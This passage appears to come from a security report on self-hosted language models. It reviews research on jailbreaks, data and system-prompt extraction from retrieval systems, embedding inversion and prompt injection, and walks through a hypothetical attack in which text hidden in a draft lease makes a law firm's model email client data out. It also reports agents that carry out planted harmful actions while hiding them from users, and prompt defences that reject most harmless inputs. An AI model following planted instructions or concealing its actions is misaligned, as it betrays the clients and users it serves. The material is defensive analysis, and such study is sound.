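Rate limits slow repeated jailbreak attempts, and logs record them. An open server with no limit might answer 100 short requests in a few minutes. A limit of ten an hour would stretch that to ten hours. A front end that counted refusals for each account could alert someone long before then, without storing the text of any prompt. The limit should apply to accounts as well as IP addresses, because addresses are easy to change.

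Neither measure can detect attempts on a private copy. An attacker who has found a working jailbreak on one may need to send it only once. Limits still help against attacks that depend on the firm's instructions and documents, because a downloaded copy doesn't include them. Limits also restrict how much computing an intruder can use for free.

### How much jailbreaks matter on an exposed server

People can easily get forbidden text without jailbreaking an exposed model, so jailbreaks are probably not the main danger of exposure, although some writers treat them as such. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, found 11,598 such models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads. Closing every exposed server would leave all of them available. Intruders seem to know this, since jailbreaks and attempts to extract system prompts made up less than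 2% of requests to Lenhard's decoys, and the jailbreak that Symantec captured was meant for commercial models.

An exposed server could add to the harm if it ran a model that the intruder couldn't run himself. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, but free access to a model of that strength would still be useful to a criminal. CAISI ran GLM-5.2, a weaker model, on data-centre processors that few people own. Exposed servers that run such models are unusual, though. SentinelLABS found that the most common models on exposed hosts had 8 to 14 billion parameters, small enough for an intruder to run on a good home computer. Kimi K3 attempted the attack without a jailbreak, so better resistance to jailbreaks would not have prevented it.

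Leaked data and misused tools are different because they harm the operator, and an attacker can't get the same data or access elsewhere. The law firm's client files, for example, aren't on Hugging Face. Refusal training offers little protection against these harms, since developers train models to refuse requests about weapons or malware, and a question about when a client's lease expires or a request to forward an email looks harmless. Whether the model should comply depends on who is asking, which the front end can check and the model usually can't.

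If the firm offers a public chat page, a jailbreak can still hurt it. A visitor could get the model to write something offensive and publish a screenshot with the firm's name on it. Based on Cisco's figures, this would be less likely with GPT-OSS-20b than with Mistral Large 2. However, the choice of model would not stop the visitor from reading a lease if the front end let everyone search the client files.

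## Experiments that extract data by questioning the model

A model can repeat any text in its input, so people who read its replies may learn what the front end gave it. If a RAG system searches every file for every caller, an ordinary question is enough to extract text from those files. Getting a system prompt usually takes an attack, and stored embeddings don't normally appear in replies. Extracting data through replies doesn't require a software bug like Ollama's memory flaw or a tool that sends data out.

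### The first extraction studies

In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built RAG systems on two collections of private text: 500,000 emails from employees of the energy company Enron and 200,000 doctor-patient conversations. They sent 250 prompts meant to make the model copy out the retrieved text. With GPT-3.5 and the Enron emails, 116 of the prompts (46%) got the model to copy at least 20 tokens in a row.

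The team then tried to extract particular kinds of information. Using 250 prompts per collection, they obtained 107 pieces of personal information, such as phone numbers, and 89 medical conversations from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter version yielded more personal information (256 pieces) but fewer medical conversations (41).

The same month, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested ten open-weight models in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, using 1,165 Wikipedia articles that were probably too recent to be in the models' training data. They scored how closely each reply matched the retrieved passages, with 100 meaning identical text. Nine of the ten models scored above 70, and the highest, Qwen1.5 with 72 billion parameters, scored 99. Training to follow instructions, which makes a model useful as an assistant, also made the models better at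 copying on request. It raised the score by about 66 points on average in a comparison of four models with their untuned versions.

These scores measure how much of the retrieved text a model copied, not how much of the whole document store an attacker can collect. Qi and colleagues estimated that share using GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people customise with their own files. A hundred queries recovered 41% of a 77,000-word book, or about 32,000 words. The same number of queries recovered only 3% of a 1,569,000-word collection, but that was more text, about 47,000 words.

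### System prompts

The system prompt has to be in a model's input for the model to follow it, so the model can also repeat it. Qi and colleagues extracted the system prompt of every GPT they tested. *Just Ask* (2026), a study of leading commercial models, concludes that keeping prompts secret "is not achievable with current technology".

The obvious defence is to tell the model never to reveal its instructions. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) tested such an instruction against four attacks and scored how much of the prompt's core each one recovered. The instruction cut the simplest attack's score from 13.4 points to 2.7 and the strongest attack's from 24.9 to 14.8, which is still higher than the simplest attack scored without the defence. The other two attacks had low scores to begin with, and these rose slightly.

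An operator should therefore write a system prompt assuming that users will read it. The hypothetical law firm's prompt instructs the model to answer from the files and keep clients' information separate, so a leak would be harmless. A leak would be serious if the prompt also contained the mailbox password or a list of clients.

### Documents that anyone can ask for

*RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives an example of a leak without an attack. Someone asks a medical assistant about the common side effects of radiation therapy, and the answer includes details of an identifiable patient because the search retrieved that patient's record. Search ranks passages by how well they match the question, without checking whether the person asking is allowed to see them.

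Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, measured how often a shared search exposed one department's documents to another in a test at the software company Red Hat. They invented three departments (finance, engineering and legal), gave each 100 documents and put all the documents behind one search. They then sent 300 questions from users in one department about another department's documents. Without permission checks, 98% to 100% of the searches returned at least one document the user had no right to see. Prompt injections retrieved another department's material less often, 62% to 80% of the time. Permission checks reduced both rates to zero and added about 19 milliseconds to each search.

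The test counted what the search returned, though a model might not have repeated all of it. Arceo and Narsing assume that a model may reveal anything it receives, which seems the right assumption for confidential files.

Suppose the law firm advises Harlow, a company that rents a warehouse. Harlow's file contains a partner's note that the company would pay higher rent rather than move. Three people ask what Harlow plans to do when its lease ends: the partner, a trainee who works only for other clients, and a stranger on the public chat page who works for Harlow's landlord.

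| Who asks | One shared index | Permissions checked before retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Partner in charge | Harlow would pay more rather than move | The same answer |
| Trainee on other matters | The same answer | Nothing from Harlow's file |
| Stranger | The same answer | Nothing beyond the firm's public pages |

With one shared index, the search receives only the question, so it finds the same note for all three. With permission checks, the front end identifies the user from the login, looks up which files that account may open, and searches only those. A visitor with no login can search only the public pages. The stranger can't get the note by claiming to be a partner or by jailbreaking the model, because the model never receives it. The model might still invent an answer about Harlow.

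*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of public defenders, found that confidentiality was every participant's main concern, and one wanted a tool that would keep client data on site. Self-hosting can do that, but the firm still has to decide who on site may see which files.

### When to check permissions

Some systems fetch the best passages first and check permissions afterwards. A study cited in *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that this order exposed unauthorised passages in 86.1% of ordinary queries. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends enforcing the checks outside the model and before the query runs.

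Checking permissions late also makes the search less useful. Suppose the search fetches the 25 best matches and then removes those the trainee may not see. If all 25 come from other people's clients, she gets nothing, even when her own file contains the answer. Arceo and Narsing found that with this kind of filtering, the share of relevant passages in the top five results fell from 100% in a store of 100 passages to 0.2% in a store of 50,000. They recommend databases that apply the permission filter during the search. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) enforced permissions inside a PostgreSQL database of 50,000 documents and eliminated leaks between its customers.

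*Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) examines PostgreSQL and two widely used search systems, and warns that a database can leak data if it searches a shared index and filters the results by permission afterwards. A small firm could avoid this by keeping a separate index for each client.

Every document also needs a permission label. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, 12.5% of documents had lost their labels, and the system let everyone read unlabelled documents. The model then copied protected text word for word in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases. The law firm's system should withhold any document without a label.

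### Why telling the model to keep quiet is weaker

The firm could instead retrieve everything and instruct the model not to disclose confidential material. The model would then have to identify, for every question, what is confidential and who is asking. As with any trained refusal, a visitor could keep rephrasing the question until the model answered.

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks and four defences on four collections, including the Enron emails. Instructing the model to withhold private information weakened most of the attacks, as did using a second model to screen questions for bad intent. Neither defence did much against an attack made up of ordinary-sounding questions, but that attack also extracted less because the model paraphrased its sources instead of copying them.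 A strict threshold for how closely a passage must match the question stopped nearly all the attacks, but it also excluded passages that legitimate users needed.

A paraphrased leak can still harm a law firm, because Harlow's landlord wants the fact and doesn't care about the wording. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed copied phrases from the replies of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model. The filter completely stopped longer word-for-word copying, but an attacker who could adapt to each reply recovered 3.3% of the hidden facts after one question and 48.3% within three.

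More specific instructions can work well with a cooperative user. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) found that recent agents often read restricted records before checking whether the user was entitled to them. With a checklist of what to verify, the agents handled 97.2% to 100% of the access-restricted tasks correctly. The models could evidently check access but didn't detect on their own when a check was needed. Even at 97.2%, about one task in 36 fails, whereas a passage the search never retrieves cannot appear in any reply.

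### Conversation history

The model sees only the earlier turns that the front end sends with a request, so a stranger's new conversation contains only his own messages. Elzer and colleagues recorded requests for earlier messages on their decoys. Such requests would therefore normally get nothing from a real server either, unless software flaws or shared caches leaked data between users.

The risk grows when the front end saves conversations for later use. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on RAG privacy, warns that stored questions and answers can resurface for other users. If the partner at the law firm asks about Harlow and the front end saves the answer in a searchable memory, the trainee could later retrieve that answer by asking a question, even though she can't open Harlow's file. Saved answers need the same permissions as the documents they came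 from.

*MemArena* (2026) tested whether assistants with long-term memory would withhold one person's protected facts from someone who shouldn't have them. The prompts included no rule about access. Some facts stayed private, but only because the assistants didn't have them when answering. In one system that searched old conversations by keyword, the conversation with the answer was missing from the top ten results for 76.7% of the 73 questions. With a better search, the assistant would probably have leaked more facts.

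*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) proposes checking who is present before anything from memory reaches the model. For example, a fact that a user recorded in a private conversation with Alice stays out of a group conversation that includes Bob. An earlier, simpler version of this rule blocked every forbidden item in 79 invented scenarios.

### Private data used in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new material. If the law firm fine-tuned its model on old client letters, the weights could retain some of their content, and search permissions would not apply to it. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* that such a model can reveal the material in paraphrase during normal use. A stranger who found the inference server open could also bypass the front end and question the model.

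Experiments differ on how much a fine-tuned model leaks, partly because they measure different things. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) studied LoRA, a cheap and common method that trains a small set of added weights. The researchers generated text with fine-tuned models and counted the passages that matched the fine-tuning data. LoRA models were highly resistant to this kind of extraction, even when the researchers loosened the definition of a match. Earlier work cited by Zeng and colleagues similarly found that models memorize less when fine-tuning trains small added modules than when it changes the model's own output layers.

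*Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether an attacker who already has a text can determine if it was in the fine-tuning data. Models whose weights had changed were more vulnerable than models with a tuned prompt and unchanged weights. Among the models with changed weights, larger ones memorized significantly more. Both results can be true, since recognizing a letter is easier than reproducing it. For a law firm, though, confirming that a letter exists may be enough to breach confidentiality.

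Fine-tuning can also bring out text from a model's earlier training. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes experiments in which ChatGPT, after fine-tuning on other data, produced pieces of *New York Times* articles. This is a copyright problem for the developer. Someone who fine-tuned a downloaded copy of the law firm's base model in the same way would find nothing from the firm's files, because the base model never contained them.

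Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft propose giving a fine-tuned model only to people who are allowed to read every document used to train it. Microsoft applies a version of this rule in a product for fine-tuning models on company data. Under this rule, each confidential document added to the training set can reduce the number of people who may use the model. The law firm could fine-tune on contract templates that all its lawyers may read and leave client facts in the document store, where it can change permissions or delete a file without retraining the model.

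### Stored embeddings

A RAG system stores a numerical vector, or embedding, for each passage it may need to find. Others may be able to recover the text from these embeddings, even when a company keeps only the embeddings in order to hold less personal data. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) notes that operators commonly assume this is impossible.

*Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) summarises earlier results on recovering text from embeddings. In 2020, researchers recovered 50% to 70% of the words in a sentence. By 2023, another team could exactly reconstruct 92% of texts of 32 tokens, or about two dozen words. Passages in a document store are often several hundred tokens long, so the 92% figure may not apply to them.

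The subject matter of the text also affects how much an attacker can recover. Liu and colleagues describe a test on clinical notes in which a standard tool recovered almost nothing, even from unprotected embeddings, because it handled medical language badly. A standard tool might also do poorly on legal documents, but an attacker could train one on legal text.

Chatting with the model does not give an attacker the stored embeddings. According to *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026), these attacks assume access to both the embeddings and the model that produced them. Anyone can download an open-weight embedding model, so the main difficulty is getting the stored embeddings. The embedding models that scans find on exposed servers don't provide those, because they convert only the text a caller supplies.

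An intruder who gains access to the store usually doesn't need to reconstruct passages from their embeddings, because most RAG systems keep the original text with them. Bodea and colleagues found no research on protecting that text. Reconstruction matters more when embeddings are stored apart from the text, for example in a backup or with an outside search service. It also matters after deletion, because some databases only mark an embedding as deleted and keep it until someone rebuilds the index.

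### From the laboratory to real deployments

Laboratory extraction rates probably overstate how easily a stranger could copy a whole document store. They are less informative about the danger of a single targeted question.

Copying a store takes many queries. *SNAPRAG* (2026), which aims to make extraction more efficient, measured the share of passages recovered from five test systems over up to 2,000 queries. If the law firm limited visitors to ten questions an hour, 2,000 queries from one account would take 200 hours, or more than eight days. But Harlow's landlord needs only one question, which a rate limit would not stop.

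Test data that the model saw in training can also inflate the rates. In the 2024 experiments by Qi and colleagues, Llama 2 models copied *Harry Potter* more faithfully than new Wikipedia articles, by 6 to 12 points, probably because they had seen the books in training. A law firm's files are more like the new articles. A thief also lacks the original documents that researchers can check each reply against, and so has to guess which parts the model invented.

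Tests of defences can understate the risk of leakage. Of the 118 defence papers that Liu and colleagues reviewed, 51 allowed the attacker only one query, and 11 allowed several queries adapted to the replies. Only 16 considered an authorised user who takes more data than they should, such as a curious trainee. Most used public question-and-answer collections with little sensitive content, so a low leakage rate in them is weak evidence that client files would be safe.

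Qi and colleagues' 2024 test was closer to a real deployment, because it used 25 randomly chosen GPTs that other people had built and put online. All 25 leaked content from their files within two queries. The files were evidently within reach of strangers, but the test can't show whether anyone other than the researchers took them. The decoys discussed earlier can't show this either, because they had no document stores to question.

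Victims would have trouble noticing this kind of loss. The landlord's question looks like one a client might ask, the system works normally, and many operators keep no record of prompts. The law firm could log which files each account's questions retrieve, without storing the questions. It would then at least know that a visitor to the public page had received something from Harlow's file.

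## Experiments with instructions hidden in documents and web pages

Permission checks would stop Harlow's landlord from getting the partner's note through the public chat page, but the landlord could still email the partner a draft lease with an instruction hidden in it. When the partner asks about the draft, the front end searches with the partner's permissions, so the note and the hidden instruction can reach the model together. Closing the inference server's port would not prevent this, because the front end passes the draft to the model.

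Measured success rates for hidden-instruction attacks range from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, how the planted text reaches it, what the attacker wants it to do and how long the attacker keeps trying.

### Why a model follows text it should only read

The chat template marks the parts of a request, but the model receives the markers and everything between them as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to give some parts more weight than others, but no separate mechanism stops a model from following an instruction in the wrong part.

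David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues that prompt injection differs from SQL injection. A database treats commands and data differently, so programmers can keep them apart with a parameterised query. The program fixes the command in advance and supplies the user's text as a value, which the database never runs as a command. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, so programmers have no equivalent fix, and David C thinks they may never have one.

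David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using rights the outsider lacks. At the law firm, the model is the deputy and the rights are the partner's. At worst, an attacker could do anything he could do with direct access to the model's tools. David C suggests that a language model may be wrong for the job if an organisation can't accept the remaining risk.

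Developers can make attacks fail more often by training models to prioritize instructions over data and by marking which text is data. David C accepts this, and test results support it. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that one standard attack succeeded in 47.7% of cases against GPT-4o. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) used the same attack on a smaller sample of similar cases, and it succeeded in 4.1% of them against Claude Haiku 5.5.

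That is a large improvement, but it isn't a boundary. A parameterised query works for every input, whereas an attacker who fails against a model can reword the text and try again. Damianakis and Psounis also cite research which found that models internally represent planted text in the user's style as if the user had written it, even when it appears between the markers for tool results, and that this confusion predicts whether an attack succeeds.

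### How the data gets out

An attacker who wants the partner's note has to get it into the model's input and then out of the firm. The most direct way to get it out is a tool call. If the model generates a call to send an email, the front end sends it. A tool that only reads web pages can also leak data, because the address it requests can contain text from a client file.

Willison describes how the security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Antigravity, Google's programming tool, using instructions hidden in an online guide. The nearly invisible text led the agent to collect passwords and code from the user's project and send them out by opening the attacker's website in a browser. Antigravity isn't self-hosted, but an agent on a self-hosted model would be open to the same attack if it could browse the web and read private files.

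Data can also leave through a link or image in the model's reply. If the chat page displays images from outside addresses, the lawyer's browser requests each one automatically, and the image's address can contain stolen text. A link works the same way, but the lawyer has to click it. An egress filter on the firm's server would miss both, since the request comes from the lawyer's laptop.

The reply normally goes only to the lawyer. It becomes a leak when someone passes it on, for example when the partner asks for a draft answer to the landlord's solicitors and sends it without reading it closely.

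### Willison's three conditions at the law firm

An attack on the law firm would bring together Willison's three conditions (private data, untrusted content and an outward channel) in a few steps:

1. The landlord's side emails a draft lease that contains an instruction in type too small to notice.
2. The partner asks the model to compare the draft with Harlow's file. The front end puts the draft, passages from the file and the question into one request, so untrusted content and private data are now side by side.
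3. The model follows the planted instruction and asks the email tool to send a summary of Harlow's position to an outside address.
4. The front end checks that the partner may send email and sends the message.
5. The model finishes the comparison, and the partner sees a normal answer.

The theft fails if any one of the three conditions is missing. The model would have nothing to send if the request contained nothing from Harlow's file, and the landlord could not instruct the model if the request contained no outside text. But the partner needs to compare the other side's draft with the client's file, so the outward channel is the easiest condition for the firm to give up.

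Giving it up would prevent data theft, but planted text could still make the model misreport the lease, for example by giving the wrong date for a rent review. That attack can work without private data or a way to send data out, as long as a lawyer trusts the answer.

### AgentDojo, a common test

Most of the experiments use AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates an office with email and a calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The original version has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and 629 attack cases. Each case pairs a task with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker, and places the attacker's text where the agent will read it.

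The test measures how many tasks the agent completes with no attack, how many under attack, and how often the attacker achieves their goal. A program checks the result by inspecting the simulated accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using another language model as judge because planted text might fool the judge too.

The table combines the original 2024 results, which *CorrGRPO* (2026) reprints, with tests from 2026. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3.6. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro in three of the four settings. All figures are for a fixed attack with no added defences.

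| Model | Tested | Weights | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | Closed | 69.0% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | Open | 34.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2026 | Closed | 82.7% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2026 | Open | 29.8% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 2026 | Open | 87.0% | 28.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 2026 | Open | 89.5% | under 10% |

A low attack success rate can mean that a model is not very capable. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models were often easier to attack, because weaker ones failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. The newer open-weight models don't follow this pattern. Qwen3.6-35B completes almost three times as many tasks as Llama 3.3 70B, yet attacks on it succeed slightly less often.

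An attack can also disrupt work without reaching its goal. Qwen3.6-35B completed 87.0% of tasks when nobody interfered and 72.0% in the attack cases.

The attacker needs to know little about the target. Debenedetti and colleagues' attack worked against GPT-4o 45.8% of the time without naming the user or the model. Naming both correctly added only 1.9 percentage points, but getting either name wrong roughly halved the success rate.

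The percentages depend heavily on the set-up. Damianakis and Psounis tested the same Qwen model with the same attack text and measured a success rate of 10.4% rather than 28.3%. They used a later version of AgentDojo in which 560 of 949 cases are office tasks, compared with 240 of 629 in the original. The attack worked in only about 0.5% of their office cases and 24.6% of the others. With the original mix, their rate would be (240 × 0.005 + 389 × 0.246) / 629, or about 15%, so the mix accounts for less than a third of the gap. The rest presumably comes from other differences, such as the system prompt.

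The user's wording also affects how often attacks succeed. *AutoDojo* sorted tasks by how much the user left for the agent to decide. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash in the banking setting, its attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the action open and 13.9% of the time when the user specified everything. A lawyer who tells the model to deal with an email therefore probably takes a greater risk than one who asks what date the email proposes.

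### Planted goals that resemble the user's task

The attacks in AgentDojo usually have a goal unrelated to the user's task, which may make them easier to resist. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested planted instructions to carry out a slightly wrong version of what the user wanted. In one banking case, the attacker's text raised a regular payment from 50 to 51 and changed nothing else.

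The researchers tried three planted instructions on each case and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. They wrote the instructions in advance and used the same ones for every model. Besides AgentDojo, they used ten sets of document tasks, mostly answering questions and writing summaries. These tasks are closer than AgentDojo's to what the law firm's chat page does.

| Model | AgentDojo, unrelated goal | AgentDojo, altered task | Documents, unrelated goal | Documents, wrong answer |
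|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.4% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 0.4% | 33.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 1.1% | 36.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 0.9% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 15.5% | 51.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 21.5% | 3.2% | 36.7% |

Every model did much worse when the planted goal resembled the task, including Meta-SecAlign, an open-weight model that Meta trained to resist prompt injection. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash come from developers that usually publish their models' weights, and the results for these three models overlap with those for the closed ones. GPT-5.6 Sol was about as easy to mislead as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on AgentDojo, while Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted better.

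The ranking is approximate. Gong and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and set it to low for the other commercial models. They ran every model except Meta-SecAlign through its maker's service, so a compressed, self-hosted copy might behave differently. In the document tasks, the attacks aimed for wrong answers. Human experts checked a sample of these answers and agreed that 91.3% were wrong.

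A slightly wrong answer is a realistic danger for a law firm. A misreported deadline helps an opponent more than a rude message on the partner's screen would, and the partner is less likely to notice the wrong deadline.

### Attackers who adapt

As well as fixed attacks, which make only one attempt, Damianakis and Psounis tested programs that write a planted text, watch what the agent does and try again. These programs have access to the user's task and to the agent's visible actions after each attempt, which is more information than most real attackers would have.

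The fixed attack succeeded about two and a half times as often against Qwen3.6-35B (10.4%) as against Claude Haiku 5.5 (4.1%). The gap was much larger with the strongest adaptive attacker, which reached 84.1% against Qwen within 41 attempts per scenario but only 5.2% against Haiku with 100 attempts. A second attacker, which needed no training, succeeded in 68.2% of scenarios against Qwen and 6.2% against Haiku.

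This is the widest gap between an open-weight and a hosted model in any of these tests, but it compares only two models. The Haiku test used 97 scenarios and the Qwen test 949, so Haiku's 5.2% represents five scenarios. The researchers also used Qwen itself to write the second attacker's texts. Gong and colleagues' results suggest that the gap would be much smaller for some other pairs of models.

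Open weights make the generous assumptions about the attacker more realistic. Harlow's landlord can't see which attempts fail inside the law firm, but he can test them on his own copy of the firm's model. He wouldn't have the firm's system prompt or files, but he could guess the partner's question fairly well, because people who receive a draft lease tend to ask for a summary or a comparison.

### Public competitions

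People can invent attacks that automated programs miss, so researchers also hold competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Participants got every model to break every type of rule in the contest. Attempts to extract confidential information succeeded 29.8% of the time with planted text and 7.8% of the time with text typed directly to the agent.

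*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition devoted to planted text. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, which acted as agents that used office and shopping tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In about four-fifths of the scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no hint of it in its final answer. For example, one attack had to get an agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary.

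Success ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates look low compared with AgentDojo's because they include every attempt, even early experiments. Participants still defeated Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

A hosted model had the worst result, but the open-weight models were generally less resistant than Claude, GPT and Grok. The difference was clearer when Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models, leaving out screen-based attacks for models that can't read images. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time against the open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B and 30% against Kimi K2 with reasoning on. For hosted models, the rate ranged from 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 51% for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. The organisers had asked providers to turn off their separate filters, so the comparison is fairer to open-weight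 models than the US government's jailbreak tests were.

Attacks that beat a strong model often beat weaker ones too. The 44 attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models in the competition, depending on the model. None of the attacks that worked on Qwen succeeded against Opus. A skilled attacker may therefore not need to know which model the law firm runs.

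A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance to attack. Models with higher scores on a difficult science test had slightly lower attack rates, but with 13 models this relationship could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.3). The developer's training methods seemed to matter more.

A single ranking isn't enough for a buyer either. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, gave 13 models the same planted text in two places, a tool's output and the tool's written description. The two placements ranked 44.9% of model pairs in opposite order. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through tool output and 74.6% through descriptions, while the rates for GPT-4.1 were 54.9% and 6.8%. The law firm's tools are its own, so tool output is the more relevant test. Descriptions would matter if it installed third-party tools.

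### Agents that people run themselves

OpenClaw, the agent that NVIDIA's NemoClaw installs, is now a common subject of these experiments. According to *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), it reads untrusted text from several messaging services and the web, and can use the owner's files, command line and logged-in websites. The paper cites an audit that put OpenClaw's resistance to prompt injection at 57%.

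In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran the most realistic test. They installed OpenClaw on a rented server and connected it to working email, chat and cryptocurrency accounts they controlled. In 169 test cases, they planted text meant to make the agent do things such as send out a summary of the inbox, turn off the firewall or transfer money.

| Model | Email (50 cases) | Local documents (50 cases) | Group chat (15 cases) | All 169 cases | All except group chat |
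|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2% | 0% | 100% | 10.7% | 1.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6% | 12% | 100% | 16.6% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 20% | 34% | 100% | 27.2% | 20.1% |
| GLM-5 | 6% | 50% | 100% | 27.8% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 30% | 100% | 29.6% | 22.7% |

Group-chat attacks succeeded every time against all five models, at least partly because OpenClaw labelled messages from anyone in the group as if they came from the user. A model could therefore treat even a stranger's message as the user's instruction. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded with Claude Opus 4.6, 15 came through group chat.

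A lawyer who pastes an email into the question box makes a similar mistake by hand, because the front end then labels the sender's words as the lawyer's. Damianakis and Psounis report a related problem at Anthropic, where training to recognise planted instructions in tool results made early versions of one model more likely to follow instructions in pasted text.

The emails and local documents contained the same ten kinds of attack with the same five goals, but GLM-5 failed in 6% of the email cases and 50% of the document cases. The firm would therefore have to test a model on saved contracts as well as incoming mail. Kimi K2.5, from a developer that publishes its weights, did better overall than two of the three closed models. Zhao and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so small differences in the table may be chance.

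Two smaller demonstrations used web pages. In *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a page disguised as a security notice made the agent print a harmless greeting instead of doing what the user asked. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes tests in which OpenClaw often carried out commands hidden in a page. OpenClaw's keyword-based protection was inadequate because an attacker could reword the commands.

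All of these were tests or demonstrations with no real victims. They show that the attack works on agents people run themselves, but not how often criminals use it. Honeypots that don't read mail or web pages, such as Ollure, can't measure that either.

Victims may also fail to notice an attack, because an agent can carry out a harmful action and then give its user an ordinary answer, as happened in the competition's successful attacks. At the law firm, the best clue might be a message in the sent-mail folder to an address nobody recognises. In the inference server's log, the attack would look like any other request from the front end.

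## Tests of filters and protective training

The law firm could try to stop the attack on Harlow's file by having the model or a separate filter recognise the instruction hidden in the landlord's draft lease. Such defences block most attacks from a fixed list, but most defences published before 2026 failed once researchers designed attacks specifically for them and kept trying. Newer protective training does much better against the same attackers, though some attacks still succeed.

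The front end adds warning text to the prompt and filters text going to or from the model, so a caller who can reach the inference server directly bypasses both defenses. Protective training changes the model's weights, so it still applies to that caller. But it relies on the front end to mark which text came from outside, and a direct caller can mark their own text as trusted.

### Warnings and markers in the prompt

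The easiest defence to add is a sentence in the system prompt telling the model to ignore instructions it finds in documents. Spotlighting adds markers that separate trusted text from outside text. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, so the last instruction in the input is the user's.

Adding a warning or a sandwich defence to the prompt barely helps a small model. *PISmith* (2026) averaged results over 13 test sets for Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model. A fixed attack that combined several known tricks succeeded 85% of the time with no defence, 83% with a warning and 76% with a sandwich. The defences did not harm performance on ordinary tasks, where the model's score stayed within a point of 74%.

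A defense can look much better on one test than on another. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested the defenses spotlighting and sandwiching on AgentDojo in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses.

Prompt defences can also block legitimate work. In *PromptSleuth* (2025), they rejected almost no harmless inputs on the easy test set, but on the hard set they rejected 83% to 90% of harmless inputs and still missed about a third of the attacks.

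### Guard models and injection detectors

A content guard checks text for harmful material, such as instructions for making a weapon. An injection detector checks it for attempts to give the model orders. The law firm mainly needs an injection detector, because a content guard would not normally flag a request to email a summary of a client's position.

Most content guards are language models. The front end sends the guard a question or a draft reply, the guard returns a label, and the front end passes, blocks or logs the text. Meta's Llama Guard 4 checks text and images.

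Qwen3Guard, from the developers of the Qwen models, has a middle "controversial" label that lets each operator decide how strict to be (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025)). One version judges a complete text. The other judges a reply token by token as the model writes it, so the front end can stop a harmful answer partway through. *SalamahBench* (2026) lists three sizes, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

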